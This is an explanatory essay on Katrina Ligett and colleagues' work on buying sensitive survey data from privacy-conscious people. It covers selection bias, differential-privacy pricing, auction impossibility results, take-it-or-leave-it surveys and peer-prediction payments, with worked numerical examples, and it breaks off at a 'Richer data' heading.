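# Katrina Ligett on the economics of privacy and paying people for their data

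## Why sensitive data is hard to buy

Katrina Ligett is a computer scientist who works on algorithms, data privacy and game theory, the mathematical study of how people act when their outcomes depend on each other's choices. She received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2009 and taught computer science and economics at Caltech from 2011 to 2017, according to the Hebrew University's *Katrina Ligett* page. She is now a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where she directs the Federmann Center for the Study of Rationality. In some of her research, she studies how to pay people for sensitive data when they care about privacy and the price they want may reveal what they are trying to keep private.

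### Who answers, and for how much

*Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012) starts from a researcher who runs a survey to estimate what share of a population has an embarrassing medical condition. The people who have it are the least willing to answer. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 have the condition. Half of them (150) answer, as do 90% of the other 700 (630). The researcher counts 150 positives among 780 answers and reports a prevalence of 19%, when the true figure is 30%.

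This is selection bias, the error that arises when people who take part differ from those who don't. A bigger survey would not fix it. If the true share is p, and affected and unaffected people respond at rates r₁ and r₀, the estimate approaches p·r₁ / (p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀) as the survey grows, which equals p only when the two rates are the same. The problem occurs in HIV surveys. In recent Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover whole countries, between 67% and 97% of people took the HIV test, and *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* cites evidence that HIV-positive people who know or suspect their status decline more often.

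A flat reward may not help, because it attracts the people who value the money more than the trouble of taking part. If $20 brings in every unaffected person but raises the rate among the affected only from 50% to 52%, the response rate rises from 78% to 86% and the estimate drops to 18%. Something similar happened in a 2020 Norwegian survey about work during the first Covid lockdown, for which the national statistics office varied the payment at random. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) compared the participants with official records for the whole population. Without payment, 45.7% took part, and their earnings before the lockdown averaged 18% above the population's. With the highest payment, 51.6% took part, and the gap was 30%. Earnings carry less stigma than a disease, but the survey shows that payment can increase both participation and bias.

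Buying the cheapest answers can be even worse. Suppose the 700 unaffected people ask for prices spread evenly from $0 to $70, and the 300 affected people ask for prices spread evenly from $40 to $100. The cheapest 400 answers all come from unaffected people, so the estimate is zero. The cheapest 700 include 100 from affected people, so the estimate is 14%. There is some evidence that real prices follow this pattern. In *Valuating privacy*, Huberman, Adar and Fine (2005) ran auctions in which people named a price for revealing private information to a group, and found that the price depended on how desirable the trait was relative to the group. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) report that the information included weight and age.

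Statisticians often try to correct the sample afterwards. The best-known method, from 1979, is part of the work that won the economist James Heckman a Nobel prize. It fits two equations together, one for whether a person answers and one for what the answer would be. People who are unusually reluctant to answer, given everything the researcher can observe about them, may also be unusually likely to have the condition, and the method estimates that correlation and adjusts for it. Because the refusers' answers are missing, the estimate depends on an assumed shape for the joint distribution, a bell curve in the classic version. In practice, the method also needs something that changes response rates without changing the responses themselves. Randomised payments are one candidate, as *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) notes. *Using interviewer random effects to remove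 selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the interviewer's identity, because some interviewers are better at winning consent but none of them affects whether a person has HIV.

Ligett and Roth argue that such corrections are only as good as their assumptions, and the Norwegian records support this. Dutz and colleagues tried a range of existing methods and got either very wide ranges or estimates far from the truth. Bounds based on almost no assumptions put employment before the lockdown between 30% and 83%; the true figure was 57%. Reweighting the participants by age, sex, schooling and immigration status more than doubled the bias in some measures. A new model, which separated people who declined the invitation from people who never saw it, came closer. Most surveys, though, have no official records to check such a model against.

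Ideally, the researcher would collect a sample that needs no correction by finding out the lowest price each person would accept and paying exactly that. The standard economic tool for this is a direct revelation mechanism, which asks people to report that price and sets payments from the reports, under rules that make it in their interest to answer honestly. With sensitive data, however, the report itself reveals private information. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, imagine a survey of AIDS prevalence that begins by asking everyone how much they value their privacy. If the honest answers form a high cluster and a low one, the surveyor has learnt something about the prevalence before buying any data, and the people in the high cluster have already lost some privacy without being paid for it.

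### A unit for privacy

Anyone who wants to pay for lost privacy needs a unit to count it in. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, provides one. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data, and a computation A that involves some randomness. A is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

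Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

The privacy parameter ε limits how much privacy a person can lose, and larger values mean weaker protection. At ε = 0 the output reveals nothing about her. At ε = 0.1 a change in her data can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.105. The same limit applies to whatever anyone later does with the output. Ghosh and Roth (2011) give the example of health insurance in *Selling Privacy at Auction*. If a person would otherwise have a 10% chance of being refused insurance, a use of her data at ε = 0.1 can raise that chance to at most about 11%.

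The guarantee covers only what follows from one person's data. *Privacy and Data-Based Research* (Heffetz and Ligett, 2014) describes a study that finds a correlation between smoking and cancer. Observers may then draw conclusions about a particular smoker's health, which she may resent, but they would have drawn the same conclusions if she had stayed out of the study. The losses add up for groups, so a change in the data of k people can multiply a probability by as much as e^(kε).

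The usual way to publish a count privately is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density, (1/2b)·e^(−|x|/b), peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, so a scale of b = 1/ε is enough. If ε = 0.5, then b = 2. If 3 people out of 10 have the condition and the published figure is 5, that figure is 2 above the true count. If one more person had the condition, it would be only 1 above. A figure of 5 is more likely in the second case by a factor of e^(−1/2) / e^(−1) = e^0.5 (about 1.65), which is exactly the permitted limit. An observer who sees the 5 therefore has only weak evidence about any one of the ten. The noise has a standard deviation of √2·b, or about 2.8, which is nearly as large as a count of 3 but hardly matters to a count of 300.

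Ghosh and Roth use this to derive a price. Let v be the value a person attaches to her expected future. A use of her data at level ε can change that expectation by at most a factor of e^ε, so she could lose at most (e^ε − 1)·v, or about vε when ε is small. They take vε as her privacy cost, and only she knows v. Someone with v = $50 would want $5 for a use at ε = 0.1. But the derivation gives only an upper bound, and Pai and Roth see little support for treating that bound as the actual cost.

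### What an auction can do

In Ghosh and Roth's model, each of n people has a single bit, 1 if they have the condition and 0 otherwise, and the buyer wants the sum. The data is verifiable, meaning that people can withhold their bit but cannot falsify it, because a hospital already holds the records or a blood sample can confirm it. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues later dropped this assumption in *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014). People can still lie about v, so the rules have to make lying unprofitable. The rules must also satisfy individual rationality, meaning that nobody ends up worse off for taking part, so anyone whose data the buyer uses at level ε has to receive at least vε.

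Ghosh and Roth show that to land within αn/4 of the true count with probability two thirds, the buyer has to purchase at least 1/(αn) units of ε from at least (1 − α)n people. With 100,000 people and α = 0.01, an error below 250 requires 0.001 units from each of 99,000 people. Suppose instead that more than αn people sold less than this. At least half of them would share the same bit, and flipping αn/2 of those bits would move the true count by αn/2. The chance of an output near the old count would shrink by at most a factor of e^(1/2), from two thirds to 0.40. The accuracy target allows at most one third, so the purchase would fail to meet it. Random sampling doesn't avoid the requirement, because everyone who might be sampled loses some privacy. Purchases of this size are enough, though, for an error of about 1.6αn, or 1,600 people in the example.

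The remaining problem is close to an ordinary procurement auction, in which the buyer wants the same small quantity from a fixed number of sellers. A buyer with an accuracy target ranks people by reported cost, buys from the k cheapest and pays each the cost reported by the next person in the ranking. A seller's own report affects whether she sells but not how much she is paid, so she gains nothing by inflating it. A buyer with a fixed budget B looks for the largest k at which the k-th cheapest person would still accept B/k. Raising k splits the money among more people and also uses each person's data at a higher ε, 1/(n − k), so the budget soon limits k. Ghosh and Roth show that no other truthful, individually rational scheme that buys the same amount from every seller at one price does better.

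These auctions buy from the cheapest sellers, but they limit the resulting bias by buying from nearly everyone and counting each missing person as one half. In the town of 1,000, the cheapest 950 include 250 of the 300 affected people, and the missing 50 add 25, for an estimate of 275 before noise. Whoever the missing people are, leaving them out can change the estimate by at most 25. The noise has a scale of 50 here and grows with the number of people left out, so a small budget produces a poor estimate.

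Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, point out that the proof of honesty works only if vε is each person's exact cost, not just an upper bound. The auctions also make a larger simplification, which is that the buyer pays for using the bit but may use the reported v for free. This is reasonable only if costs reveal nothing about the data, or if people do not mind what their costs reveal.

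### When the price gives away the secret

Ghosh and Roth then treat the reported v as sensitive too, so the privacy guarantee has to cover v and the bit together. They prove that if v can be arbitrarily large, no individually rational direct revelation mechanism can guarantee an error below n/2. A buyer could get the same guarantee by answering n/2 without asking anyone.

To see why, suppose a mechanism keeps its error below n/2 with probability at least two thirds on every population. On any given population, the estimate falls in one half of the range from 0 to n with probability at most one half. Say this is the upper half. If everyone had the condition instead, the true count would be n, and the estimate would have to fall in the upper half with probability at least two thirds. By the rule for groups, this change can multiply the probability of the upper half by at most e raised to the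 sum of everyone's ε. Hence 2/3 ≤ ½·e^(sum of ε), so the sum is at least ln(4/3), about 0.29, whatever the values of v.

Individual rationality requires the buyer to pay for that loss. Each person receives at least vε in every outcome, so the total payment is at least about 0.29 times the smallest v in the population. If everyone's v is $1 million, the buyer always pays at least about $288,000.

The buyer sees the total payment, so it is part of the output and must also be private. An output with probability zero for one population must then have probability zero for every population, because e^ε times zero is zero. So a total below $288,000 can never occur, even in a town where everyone would sell for a cent. The same reasoning applies if v is $1 billion or any larger amount, so no finite payment is possible.

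Researchers have tried to drop most of the assumptions in this argument. The proof no longer works if v is capped, but people whose v exceeds the cap will not take part. Ghosh and Roth reject the cap because it brings back selection bias. If the payments were hidden from outsiders, the buyer could ask each person for v, pay vε and publish a noisy count. This would be accurate and individually rational, but everyone would have an incentive to overstate v. Nissim and colleagues prove that hiding the payments does not avoid the impossibility if the mechanism has to be truthful, even if only for people who place no value on privacy. The impossibility also holds under a looser form of differential privacy that permits a small additional probability δ of larger leaks.

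Another option is to assume something about how v relates to the condition. Fleischer and Lyu (2012), as summarised by Pai and Roth, assume the buyer knows the distribution of v among people with the condition and among people without it. The buyer can then offer the two groups different prices, chosen so that both accept at the same rate and acceptance reveals nothing about the condition. Few buyers have that knowledge. Nissim and colleagues make the weaker assumptions that the condition does not lower a person's v and that people mind revealing v only as far as it hints at the condition. Their mechanism leaves nobody worse off and is truthful for everyone whose v is at most B/(2εn), or $50 with a budget of $10,000, 1,000 people and ε = 0.1. The error can be as large as the number of people above that threshold, plus noise of order 1/ε, so the mechanism works well only where few people value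 their privacy very highly.

Ligett and Roth don't assume that the distribution of v is known. They give up direct revelation and the promise that people who refuse lose nothing. Instead, a surveyor approaches people at random with a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a fixed price for a stated use of their data.

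## The take-it-or-leave-it survey

To predict which offers people will accept, a surveyor needs a model of what it costs them to accept. Ghosh and Roth model that cost in their auctions as vε, where ε describes the mechanism as a whole. Ligett and Roth show that this model makes absurd predictions once people can refuse an offer.

### The paradox

Suppose a surveyor stops a woman in the street, offers her money to answer a question, and promises to treat both her decision and her answer with ε-differential privacy. The promise covers a refusal too, so ε is the same whether she says yes or no. If her privacy cost depends only on ε, it is also the same either way. For example, if the cost is vε, with v = $50 and ε = 0.1, she loses $5. Accepting an offer of one cent leaves her at −$4.99 and refusing leaves her at −$5, so she should accept. The same is true for any positive price and any other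 cost formula that uses only ε. She would also lose the full $5 just by being asked, even if nobody ever used her data.

Ligett and Roth call this the "paradox" of differential privacy. They conclude that the cost model is wrong because real people turn down low offers for their data.

Other measures of cost also have problems. David Xiao proposed mutual information, which is how much the outcome reveals, on average, about a person's data. Pai and Roth describe a counterexample in which people find their taste in bread embarrassing, half prefer rye and half wheat, and everyone gets the sandwich they ask for. Honest requests reveal the preference completely while random requests reveal nothing, so honesty has a high cost by this measure. But in both cases an outsider sees a person receive rye or wheat with equal probability and can't tell which strategy she used. Ligett and Roth keep ε as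 the unit but change what people count as a cost.

### Separating the decision from the answer

Their survey has two stages. First the surveyor makes offers and counts how many people accept, without using their answers. Then the surveyor calculates the statistic from the answers of those who accepted. Each offer consists of a price p and two privacy parameters, ε₁ for the decision and ε₂ for the answer. A person who refuses loses no privacy in the second stage, because she has provided no data for it.

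She can still lose privacy in the first stage, since her decision may reveal something about her condition. Ligett and Roth assume that people mind revealing their costs only as far as those costs reveal something about the condition. Let g be the effective privacy loss from the use of her decision. It ranges from zero, if costs are unrelated to the condition, to ε₁, if her cost reveals the condition completely. The surveyor doesn't need to know where g falls in that range.

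Write c(ε) for what a privacy loss of ε costs her. She ends up with

- p − c(ε₂ + g) if she accepts,
- −c(g) if she refuses.

Since g is at most ε₁, accepting leaves her with at least p − c(ε₁ + ε₂). Refusing leaves her with at most zero, so she accepts whenever p ≥ c(ε₁ + ε₂). The survey uses the same ε in both stages, so she accepts whenever p ≥ c(2ε). With v = $50 and ε = 0.1, she is sure to accept an offer of $10.

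She may also accept less, because refusing can cost her too. If her cost is exactly v times the loss, the terms in g cancel and she accepts anything above vε, which is $5 here. Ligett and Roth don't predict how people respond to offers below c(2ε), and they don't need to, because extra acceptances only improve the sample.

### The "Harassment Mechanism"

This is the authors' own name for the first stage. The surveyor chooses a tolerable error α, sets ε = α, and proceeds in rounds:

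1. In round j, approach 100(ln j + 1)/α² random people who have not had an offer before.
2. Offer all of them the same price, (1 + η)^j dollars, where η is a fixed step such as 0.1.
3. Count the acceptances and add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε.
4. If the noisy count is below a share 1 − α/8 of the batch, start the next round. Otherwise add up the answers from this batch, add new Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, divide by the size of the batch and publish the result.

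The surveyor pays everyone who accepts, including people in earlier rounds whose answers go unused. Because each round uses a new batch of people, nobody can hold out for a better offer, and each person's decision affects only one count. The noise in step 3 therefore protects her no matter how many rounds follow.

Because the surveyor divides by the whole batch, people who refuse count as not having the condition. If 2% refuse, they can lower the estimate by at most two percentage points, even if all of them have it. In the town of 1,000 described earlier, 22% refused and the estimate was 11 points too low. The surveyor can limit the error by raising the price until hardly anyone refuses, without knowing why people refuse or how their costs relate to their health.

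The proof of accuracy allows α/4 for each of three errors, for a total of 3α/4, which is less than α. The first is sampling error, the difference between the batch and the population. The second comes from refusals, since the target permits a refusal share of α/8 and noise in the count could hide another α/8. The third is the noise in the published figure. These bounds hold if the sample is representative in every round, the noise in every count is small and the noise in the final figure is small. Each of these three conditions fails with probability at most 1/12, so the estimate is within α of the truth with probability at least 3/4, above the 2/3 that Ligett and Roth's definition of accuracy requires. The batches have to grow because every extra round adds another chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

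### An example with numbers

Let α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, so that ε is 0.1. The surveyor wants an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth and needs 98.75% of a batch to accept. Suppose that 98.75% of the population have a v of $10 or less, and that no one accepts less than the full c(2ε). For a person with v = $10, that is $10 × 0.2 = $2.

| Round | Price | People in the batch | People approached so far |
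|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | $1.46 | 23,900 | 71,800 |
| 7 | $1.95 | 29,500 | 155,300 |
| 8 | $2.14 | 30,800 | 186,000 |

The survey can stop in round 8, when the price passes $2, though an unlucky sample could delay this by a round or more. About 385 people in the last batch may refuse. If 30% of the batch have the condition and all 385 refusers are among them, the estimate is 28.75%. The noise typically moves the estimate by a few hundredths of a percentage point. The last round costs about $66,000, and all eight cost at most $309,000. If costs were exactly linear, an offer of $1 would be enough and the survey could stop after the first round, for about $11,000.

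These are very large numbers for a rough estimate. A random sample in which everybody answered would need only about 25 people to come within ten points two times in three. Ligett and Roth say they did not try to optimise the constants, so a practical version could be much smaller. But the batch size grows with 1/α², and at α = 0.01 the first batch alone is a million people.

The survey has a more serious problem if some people won't sell at any price. If 2% of the population won't, about 600 people in a batch of 30,800 will refuse, but the target of 98.75% participation allows only 385 refusals. The surveyor then keeps raising the price by 10% a round, with almost no chance of stopping. The best participation rate in the HIV surveys mentioned earlier was 97%. Those surveys did not offer people rising prices, but 98.75% is still a high target.

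### How the cost grows

Ligett and Roth compare their survey with a benchmark buyer who knows everyone's costs and has no sampling error. This buyer must offer everyone the same price for the same ε and reach an accuracy of α/32.

Let v* be the value of v that a share 1 − α/8 of the population do not exceed ($10 in the example). An accurate estimate requires a small purchase of privacy from nearly everyone, as Ghosh and Roth proved, so the benchmark buyer has to pay at least an amount proportional to v*/α. The number of people drops out, because twice as many sellers each need to sell only half as much. Ligett and Roth prove that the expected cost of their own survey is at most a constant times

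log log(α·v*) × (benchmark cost) + 1/α².

The double logarithm comes from the exponentially rising price. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the price, and the batch size grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If v* were $1,000, the price would have to reach $200. That would take 56 rounds, but the last batch would have about 50,300 people, compared with 30,800 when v* is $10.

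The term 1/α² covers the case in which the first offer is already more than people require. Even if everyone would sell their data for a cent, the surveyor in the example pays $1.10 to each of 10,000 people.

The step η can't be too small, because the early rounds together may cost up to 1/η times as much as the round in which the price becomes high enough. It can't be too large either, because the survey may continue past that round. The proof guarantees only a 3/20 chance of stopping in each later round, so the expected cost is guaranteed to be finite only if η is below 3/17, or about 18%. In the introduction to the conference version, Ligett and Roth explain the idea with a surveyor who doubles the price each time, but this proof does not cover a step that large.

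The theorem is more useful for describing growth than for setting a budget. It doesn't specify the constant, and the benchmark buyer is fairly weak, since a buyer who knew everyone's costs and could pay each person exactly that amount would spend less. Ligett and Roth's surveyor also doesn't have to follow the single-price rule, and pays people $1.10 in round 1 and $2.14 in round 8 for the same loss of privacy.

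### What refusing costs

People can't avoid hearing the surveyor's offer, and refusing it may itself reveal something about them. Suppose a woman has the condition, her v is $1,000, and her decision fully reveals that she has it. If the surveyor offers her $2.14 at ε = 0.1, accepting would leave her about $198 worse off and refusing would leave her $100 worse off. She refuses, but she would have lost nothing if the surveyor hadn't approached her.

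For another woman in the same position with v = $15, refusing costs $1.50 and accepting costs a net 86 cents ($3.00 less the payment). She accepts but still ends up worse off than if nobody had asked, so her acceptance doesn't show that the price was fair. Pai and Roth point out that such decisions only help the surveyor, who wants an accurate estimate and need not care about privacy for its own sake.

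Applying differential privacy to the decisions limits these losses only with respect to outsiders, who see the number of people approached, the prices and a noisy count. The surveyor still sees exactly who declined.

Later authors disagree about what Ligett and Roth gave up to get around the impossibility theorem. Nissim and colleagues think that measuring the decision separately from the answer effectively rules out arbitrary correlation between people's costs and their data. They add that the survey is individually rational only for people whose v is not too high. *Buying Private Data without Verification*, which Ligett and Roth wrote with Arpita Ghosh and Grant Schoenebeck, says the concession was in individual rationality, because the surveyor observes refusals but pays only the people who accept.

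The second reading fits the model better. The loss g can be as large as ε₁, which happens when the correlation is perfect, and the accuracy proof holds for any correlation. But the first reading has some support. People who refuse are missing from the final sum, so the published estimate also depends on their decisions. When costs reveal the condition, this dependence exposes them a little further, and Ligett and Roth count no cost for it.

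They defend the approach by saying that surveyors do approach people in public, and that they could not avoid the problem without relaxing some requirement. They claim only that any reasonable model of privacy costs should predict sensible answers to a simple offer, not that they have found the right model. The appeal to realism fairly describes how people behave, but it is weaker as an ethical argument because the people most exposed by the question are the ones who go unpaid. As for necessity, other researchers kept more of individual rationality by assuming more about how costs are distributed or how they relate to the data.

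### Other ways out

In *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, Fleischer and Lyu (2012) offer everyone the same take-it-or-leave-it contract. Their approach requires knowing the cost distributions of both groups. In the earlier town example, prices range from $0 to $70 for unaffected people and from $40 to $100 for affected people, so the contract could pay $63 if a person's records show no condition and $94 if they show it. Exactly 90% of each group accept, so a refusal reveals nothing about whether the person has the condition. The surveyor finds 270 affected people among the sellers and divides by 0.9 to get a total of 300.

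If the affected people wanted $60 to $120 and the surveyor didn't know, only 170 of them would accept and the estimate would fall to 189. Refusing would also suggest that a person had the condition, since 130 of the 200 people who refused would have it.

Another drawback of the contract is that it can leave sellers owing the surveyor money. The size of a payment would show which group a person belongs to, so Fleischer and Lyu add noise to it. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of $310, ten times the gap between the two prices, and about 40% of sellers would end up owing money, even though nobody loses on average.

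Roth and Schoenebeck (2012), in *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply*, assume only that the surveyor knows the overall distribution of people's costs. Those costs may be related to the data in any way. Each person states her cost, and the surveyor then draws a price at random and buys her data if the price covers that cost. Her statement doesn't affect the price, so she has no reason to lie. If the price is $20 or $100 with equal probability, someone with a cost of $10 always sells, and someone with a cost of $80 sells half the time. When the person with the $80 cost does sell, the surveyor counts her answer twice to make up for the times she doesn't. On average this gives the right total, no matter which people have the condition.

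Knowing the distribution helps the surveyor choose the random prices that give the most precise estimate for the money. A mistake about the distribution wastes money but doesn't bias the result, as long as the highest price covers everyone's cost. However, Roth and Schoenebeck treat the cost of taking part as a fixed sum and offer no privacy guarantee. They don't compensate a person for the disclosure if her stated cost reveals her condition, so they don't address the problem that makes the impossibility theorem hold.

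Nissim and colleagues protect the people whom Ligett and Roth leave uncompensated. Their mechanism pays nothing to anyone whose v is above its threshold and counts all of them as unaffected. These people's data has no influence on the estimate, so they lose no privacy under Nissim and colleagues' assumptions, but the estimate is less accurate. Ligett and Roth's surveyor would instead keep raising the price, with no limit on spending, until most of those people accepted. Nissim and colleagues also prove that choosing the budget after seeing everyone's reported v cannot make the estimate accurate for every population.

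The main results in all four papers assume that people cannot falsify their answers. Ligett and Roth do show that a person would gain very little by lying in their survey, because a differentially private estimate hardly depends on any one answer. For the same reason, lying would also cause her very little loss, as Pai and Roth note about differentially private mechanisms in general.

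## Paying for answers that cannot be checked

Many surveys ask about things that nobody has recorded, such as drug use, so the answers can't be checked the way a diagnosis can be checked against a hospital record. A fixed payment gives people no reason to answer such questions honestly, since they earn as much for a false "no" as for a true "yes". In *Buying Private Data without Verification*, Ghosh, Ligett, Roth and Schoenebeck design payments for a survey in which each person can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

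### Betting on other people's answers

They start from peer prediction, a method Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 for paying people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. This can work if people can infer something about others from their own situation. Suppose nobody knows how common drug use is in a town. Drug users will tend to think it is more common than non-users do. If users expect 40% of the others to be users and non-users expect 20%, the surveyor can treat a "yes" as a forecast that another person will say yes with probability 40%, and a "no" as a forecast of 20%.

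To reward good forecasts, the surveyor needs a scoring rule under which people do best by forecasting what they believe. The Brier score is one. For a forecast q, it pays 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p but forecasts q gives up 2(p − q)² on average. In the example, that is 0.08:

| Her answer | Paid if the other person says yes | Paid if the other person says no | Average for a user | Average for a non-user |
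|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

If the others are honest, users do better by saying yes and non-users by saying no. But the payments reveal the answers. A woman who said no and received 0.92 knows that the person she was matched with also said no. Because all four amounts differ, an outsider who saw her payment would learn both answers.

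### Paying against a noisy average

The 2014 mechanism compares each person with everybody else instead of with one partner:

1. Each person says yes, says no or refuses. The surveyor counts a refusal as a no.
2. The surveyor adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the number of yeses and publishes the resulting share.
3. For each participant, the surveyor subtracts her own answer from the noisy total and works out s, the share of the others who said yes.
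4. The surveyor pays her a rescaled Brier score for how well her answer predicted s. People who refuse receive nothing.

Ordinary differential privacy would not allow these payments. It would require a person's own payment to be almost the same whatever she said, which would leave her no reason to be honest. The mechanism satisfies a weaker condition called joint differential privacy, which Michael Kearns, Mallesh Pai, Aaron Roth and Jonathan Ullman introduced. Let M₋ᵢ be everything that people other than person i can see, which here means the published estimate and the payments to the other n − 1 people. If b and b′ are two sets of answers that differ only in hers, then for every set S of possible outcomes,

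Pr[M₋ᵢ(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋ᵢ(b′) ∈ S].

A participant's answer can affect her own payment in any way, but it can only slightly affect what others see. *Coordination Complexity* (2015) notes that this protection holds even if any number of the other participants pool what they know. The mechanism provides it by basing each payment only on the noisy total and the recipient's own answer.

The rescaling makes honesty worthwhile despite the noise and the refusals. Let g be the gap between the two expectations (0.2 here), α the share of people the surveyor can afford to lose to refusals and lies, and β the least that honesty should earn on average. The surveyor multiplies the Brier score by

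ρ = β / (2g² − 4αg)

and shifts it so that honest users and honest non-users expect the same amount. With α = 0.05, ρ is β / (0.08 − 0.04), or 25β, and the payments simplify to

- 10βs − 2.5β for a yes,
- 3.5β − 10βs for a no.

A user expects s to be 40%, so she expects 1.5β for telling the truth and −0.5β for lying. A non-user expects s to be 20%, which gives the same two expected payments. If up to 5% of the others refuse or lie, the expected value of s can move by up to five percentage points, which changes each expected payment by at most 0.5β. Both still expect at least β for telling the truth and at most zero for lying.

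Honest people can still lose money. Someone who honestly answers no loses money if s is above 35%, and someone who honestly answers yes loses money if s is below 25%. Under one set of beliefs that fits the example, in which the rate of drug use p has density 3(1 − p)², an honest non-user in a large survey would have an 18% chance of owing money, and an honest user a 26% chance. The paper's model allows only non-negative payments, but its payment rule can produce negative ones. The surveyor could add 6.5β to every payment, which would prevent losses without making lying more attractive than honesty, but would raise the average honest payment from 1.5β to 8β.

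The scheme fails if people can infer nothing about others from their own answers, because g is then zero. It also fails whenever α is g/2 or more. In the example, people expect a rate of 25%, and their uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only five points, the gap would shrink to 1.3 points, and losing even 0.7% of the population would make the scheme fail. The method therefore suits questions to which nobody knows the rough answer. Repeating a survey every year could weaken the scheme, since each published result would reduce people's uncertainty about the next.

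### Accuracy and cost

The main theorem describes a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better on average by changing only her own behaviour, given what she believes about the others. Let v be a person's privacy cost per unit of ε, as before. The surveyor picks a value τ high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, at least a share 1 − α of the population has a v of τ or less. Each person must also believe, whatever her own answer, that anyone else has a v of τ or less with probability at least 1 − α. If α is below g/2 and β = ετ, there is an equilibrium in which everyone with a v of τ or less takes part and tells the truth. The published share is then within

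α + ln(2/δ)/(εn)

of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof compares answering honestly, lying, and refusing to answer. Honesty pays at least ετ on average, which covers a privacy cost of at most vε. Lying pays at most zero on average and refusing pays exactly zero, and both may still carry a privacy cost. A similar argument applies to people who care what the survey finds, because no single answer can change the result much.

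The surveyor never asks anyone for v, so people cannot reveal their answers by stating a price. People's costs may also be related to their answers, as long as a person learns nothing more about others from her v than from her answer. The impossibility theorem of Ghosh and Roth doesn't apply because the mechanism guarantees nothing to people whose v is above τ. They may lie or refuse, and the surveyor accepts the resulting error.

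For a total error of 2α, the surveyor can set ε = ln(2/δ)/(αn). Doubling the population then halves ε, which halves each person's payment and leaves the total payment unchanged.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed another model of privacy costs, under which the total falls. They assume that the harm from a particular outcome is at most v times the logarithm of the factor by which a person's answer can change that outcome's probability. Her answer can change each probability by at most a factor of e^ε, so the harm is at most vε in any outcome. Telling the truth instead of lying can therefore raise her expected harm only by an amount of order vε². Chen and colleagues prove a bound of 4vε², so β can fall to 4ε²τ.

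Suppose the surveyor wants to be within ten percentage points of the truth with 90% probability, τ is $50, and each person receives the 1.5β of the example:

| People | ε | Total cost, linear bound | Total cost, Chen and colleagues' assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | $4,490 | $1,080 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | $4,490 | $108 |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | $4,490 | $11 |

The totals in the last column fall as 1/n, so a surveyor could in theory make the total as small as she likes by asking more people. But they leave out the cost of contacting people, which at 50 cents a letter is $50,000 for 100,000 letters.

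The smaller payments also cover less. Under the linear bound, β covers a person's entire privacy cost, so anyone below the threshold gains on average. Under Chen and colleagues' assumption, it covers only the extra harm from honesty compared with lying or refusing. In the survey of 10,000, a woman whose v is $50 could suffer up to 30 cents of harm and receive about one cent. Answering honestly would still be her best choice, but she might have preferred not to be asked at all, as in Ligett and Roth's street survey.

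### What the surveyor has to know and hide

The surveyor has to know what people with each answer expect about the others. In the example, a yes pays more than a no exactly when a person expects s to be above 30%. If users expect 28%, they would earn 0.3β on average by truthfully saying yes and 0.7β by saying no. If non-users expect 35%, they would earn more on average by falsely saying yes. Small errors in the surveyor's estimates do no harm as long as the two groups' expectations are well apart on either side of 30%, but a surveyor who already knew people's beliefs that well might have less need for the survey.

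As in Ligett and Roth's survey, people also have to trust the surveyor, who sees every answer. The payments have to stay secret too. If the published share is 25%, participants who answer no receive β and those who answer yes receive nothing, so anyone who sees a participant's bank statement can work out her answer. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification*, no mechanism can avoid this, because a payment that rewards honesty has to depend on the answer.

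The fourth problem is that honesty is only one of several equilibria. If everyone in the example says yes regardless of the truth, s is close to 100% and each person earns about 7.5β. If everyone says no, each earns about 3.5β. Both strategies pay more than the 1.5β for honesty, and neither reveals anything about anyone. The four authors suggest that people who cannot coordinate will probably answer truthfully, but acknowledge that a group that can coordinate might not.

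Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, study this problem without privacy costs. They prove that peer prediction with yes-or-no answers always has between seven and nine equilibria, in some of which people answer partly at random. First, they choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than every other equilibrium except the two in which everyone gives the same answer. For some beliefs the rule is simple: people who disagree with their partner get nothing, and people who agree get more for one answer than for the other. Second, they fine a person whenever all the others give the same answer. Her own answer doesn't affect the fine, so the fine doesn't change what she should say, but it makes unanimity unprofitable.

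The fine works only in groups large enough that honest people rarely all agree. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 participants are enough if people believe the rate is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 90%. People must also expect one answer to be more common than the other. Otherwise, a group in which everyone swapped yes and no would look exactly like an honest one.

A surveyor would need to change this solution before using it for sensitive data. If all but one person say yes, that person's answer determines whether the others pay the fine, which violates joint differential privacy. A test based on the noisy share of yes answers might avoid this.

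It is also unclear whether people respond to such payments as the theory predicts. Kong and colleagues describe an online experiment by Gao and others in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort, and the experimenters showed participants the payments without telling them that honesty was an equilibrium. The result is weak evidence about how people answer embarrassing questions, but it suggests that surveyors should explain why honesty pays.

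### Richer data

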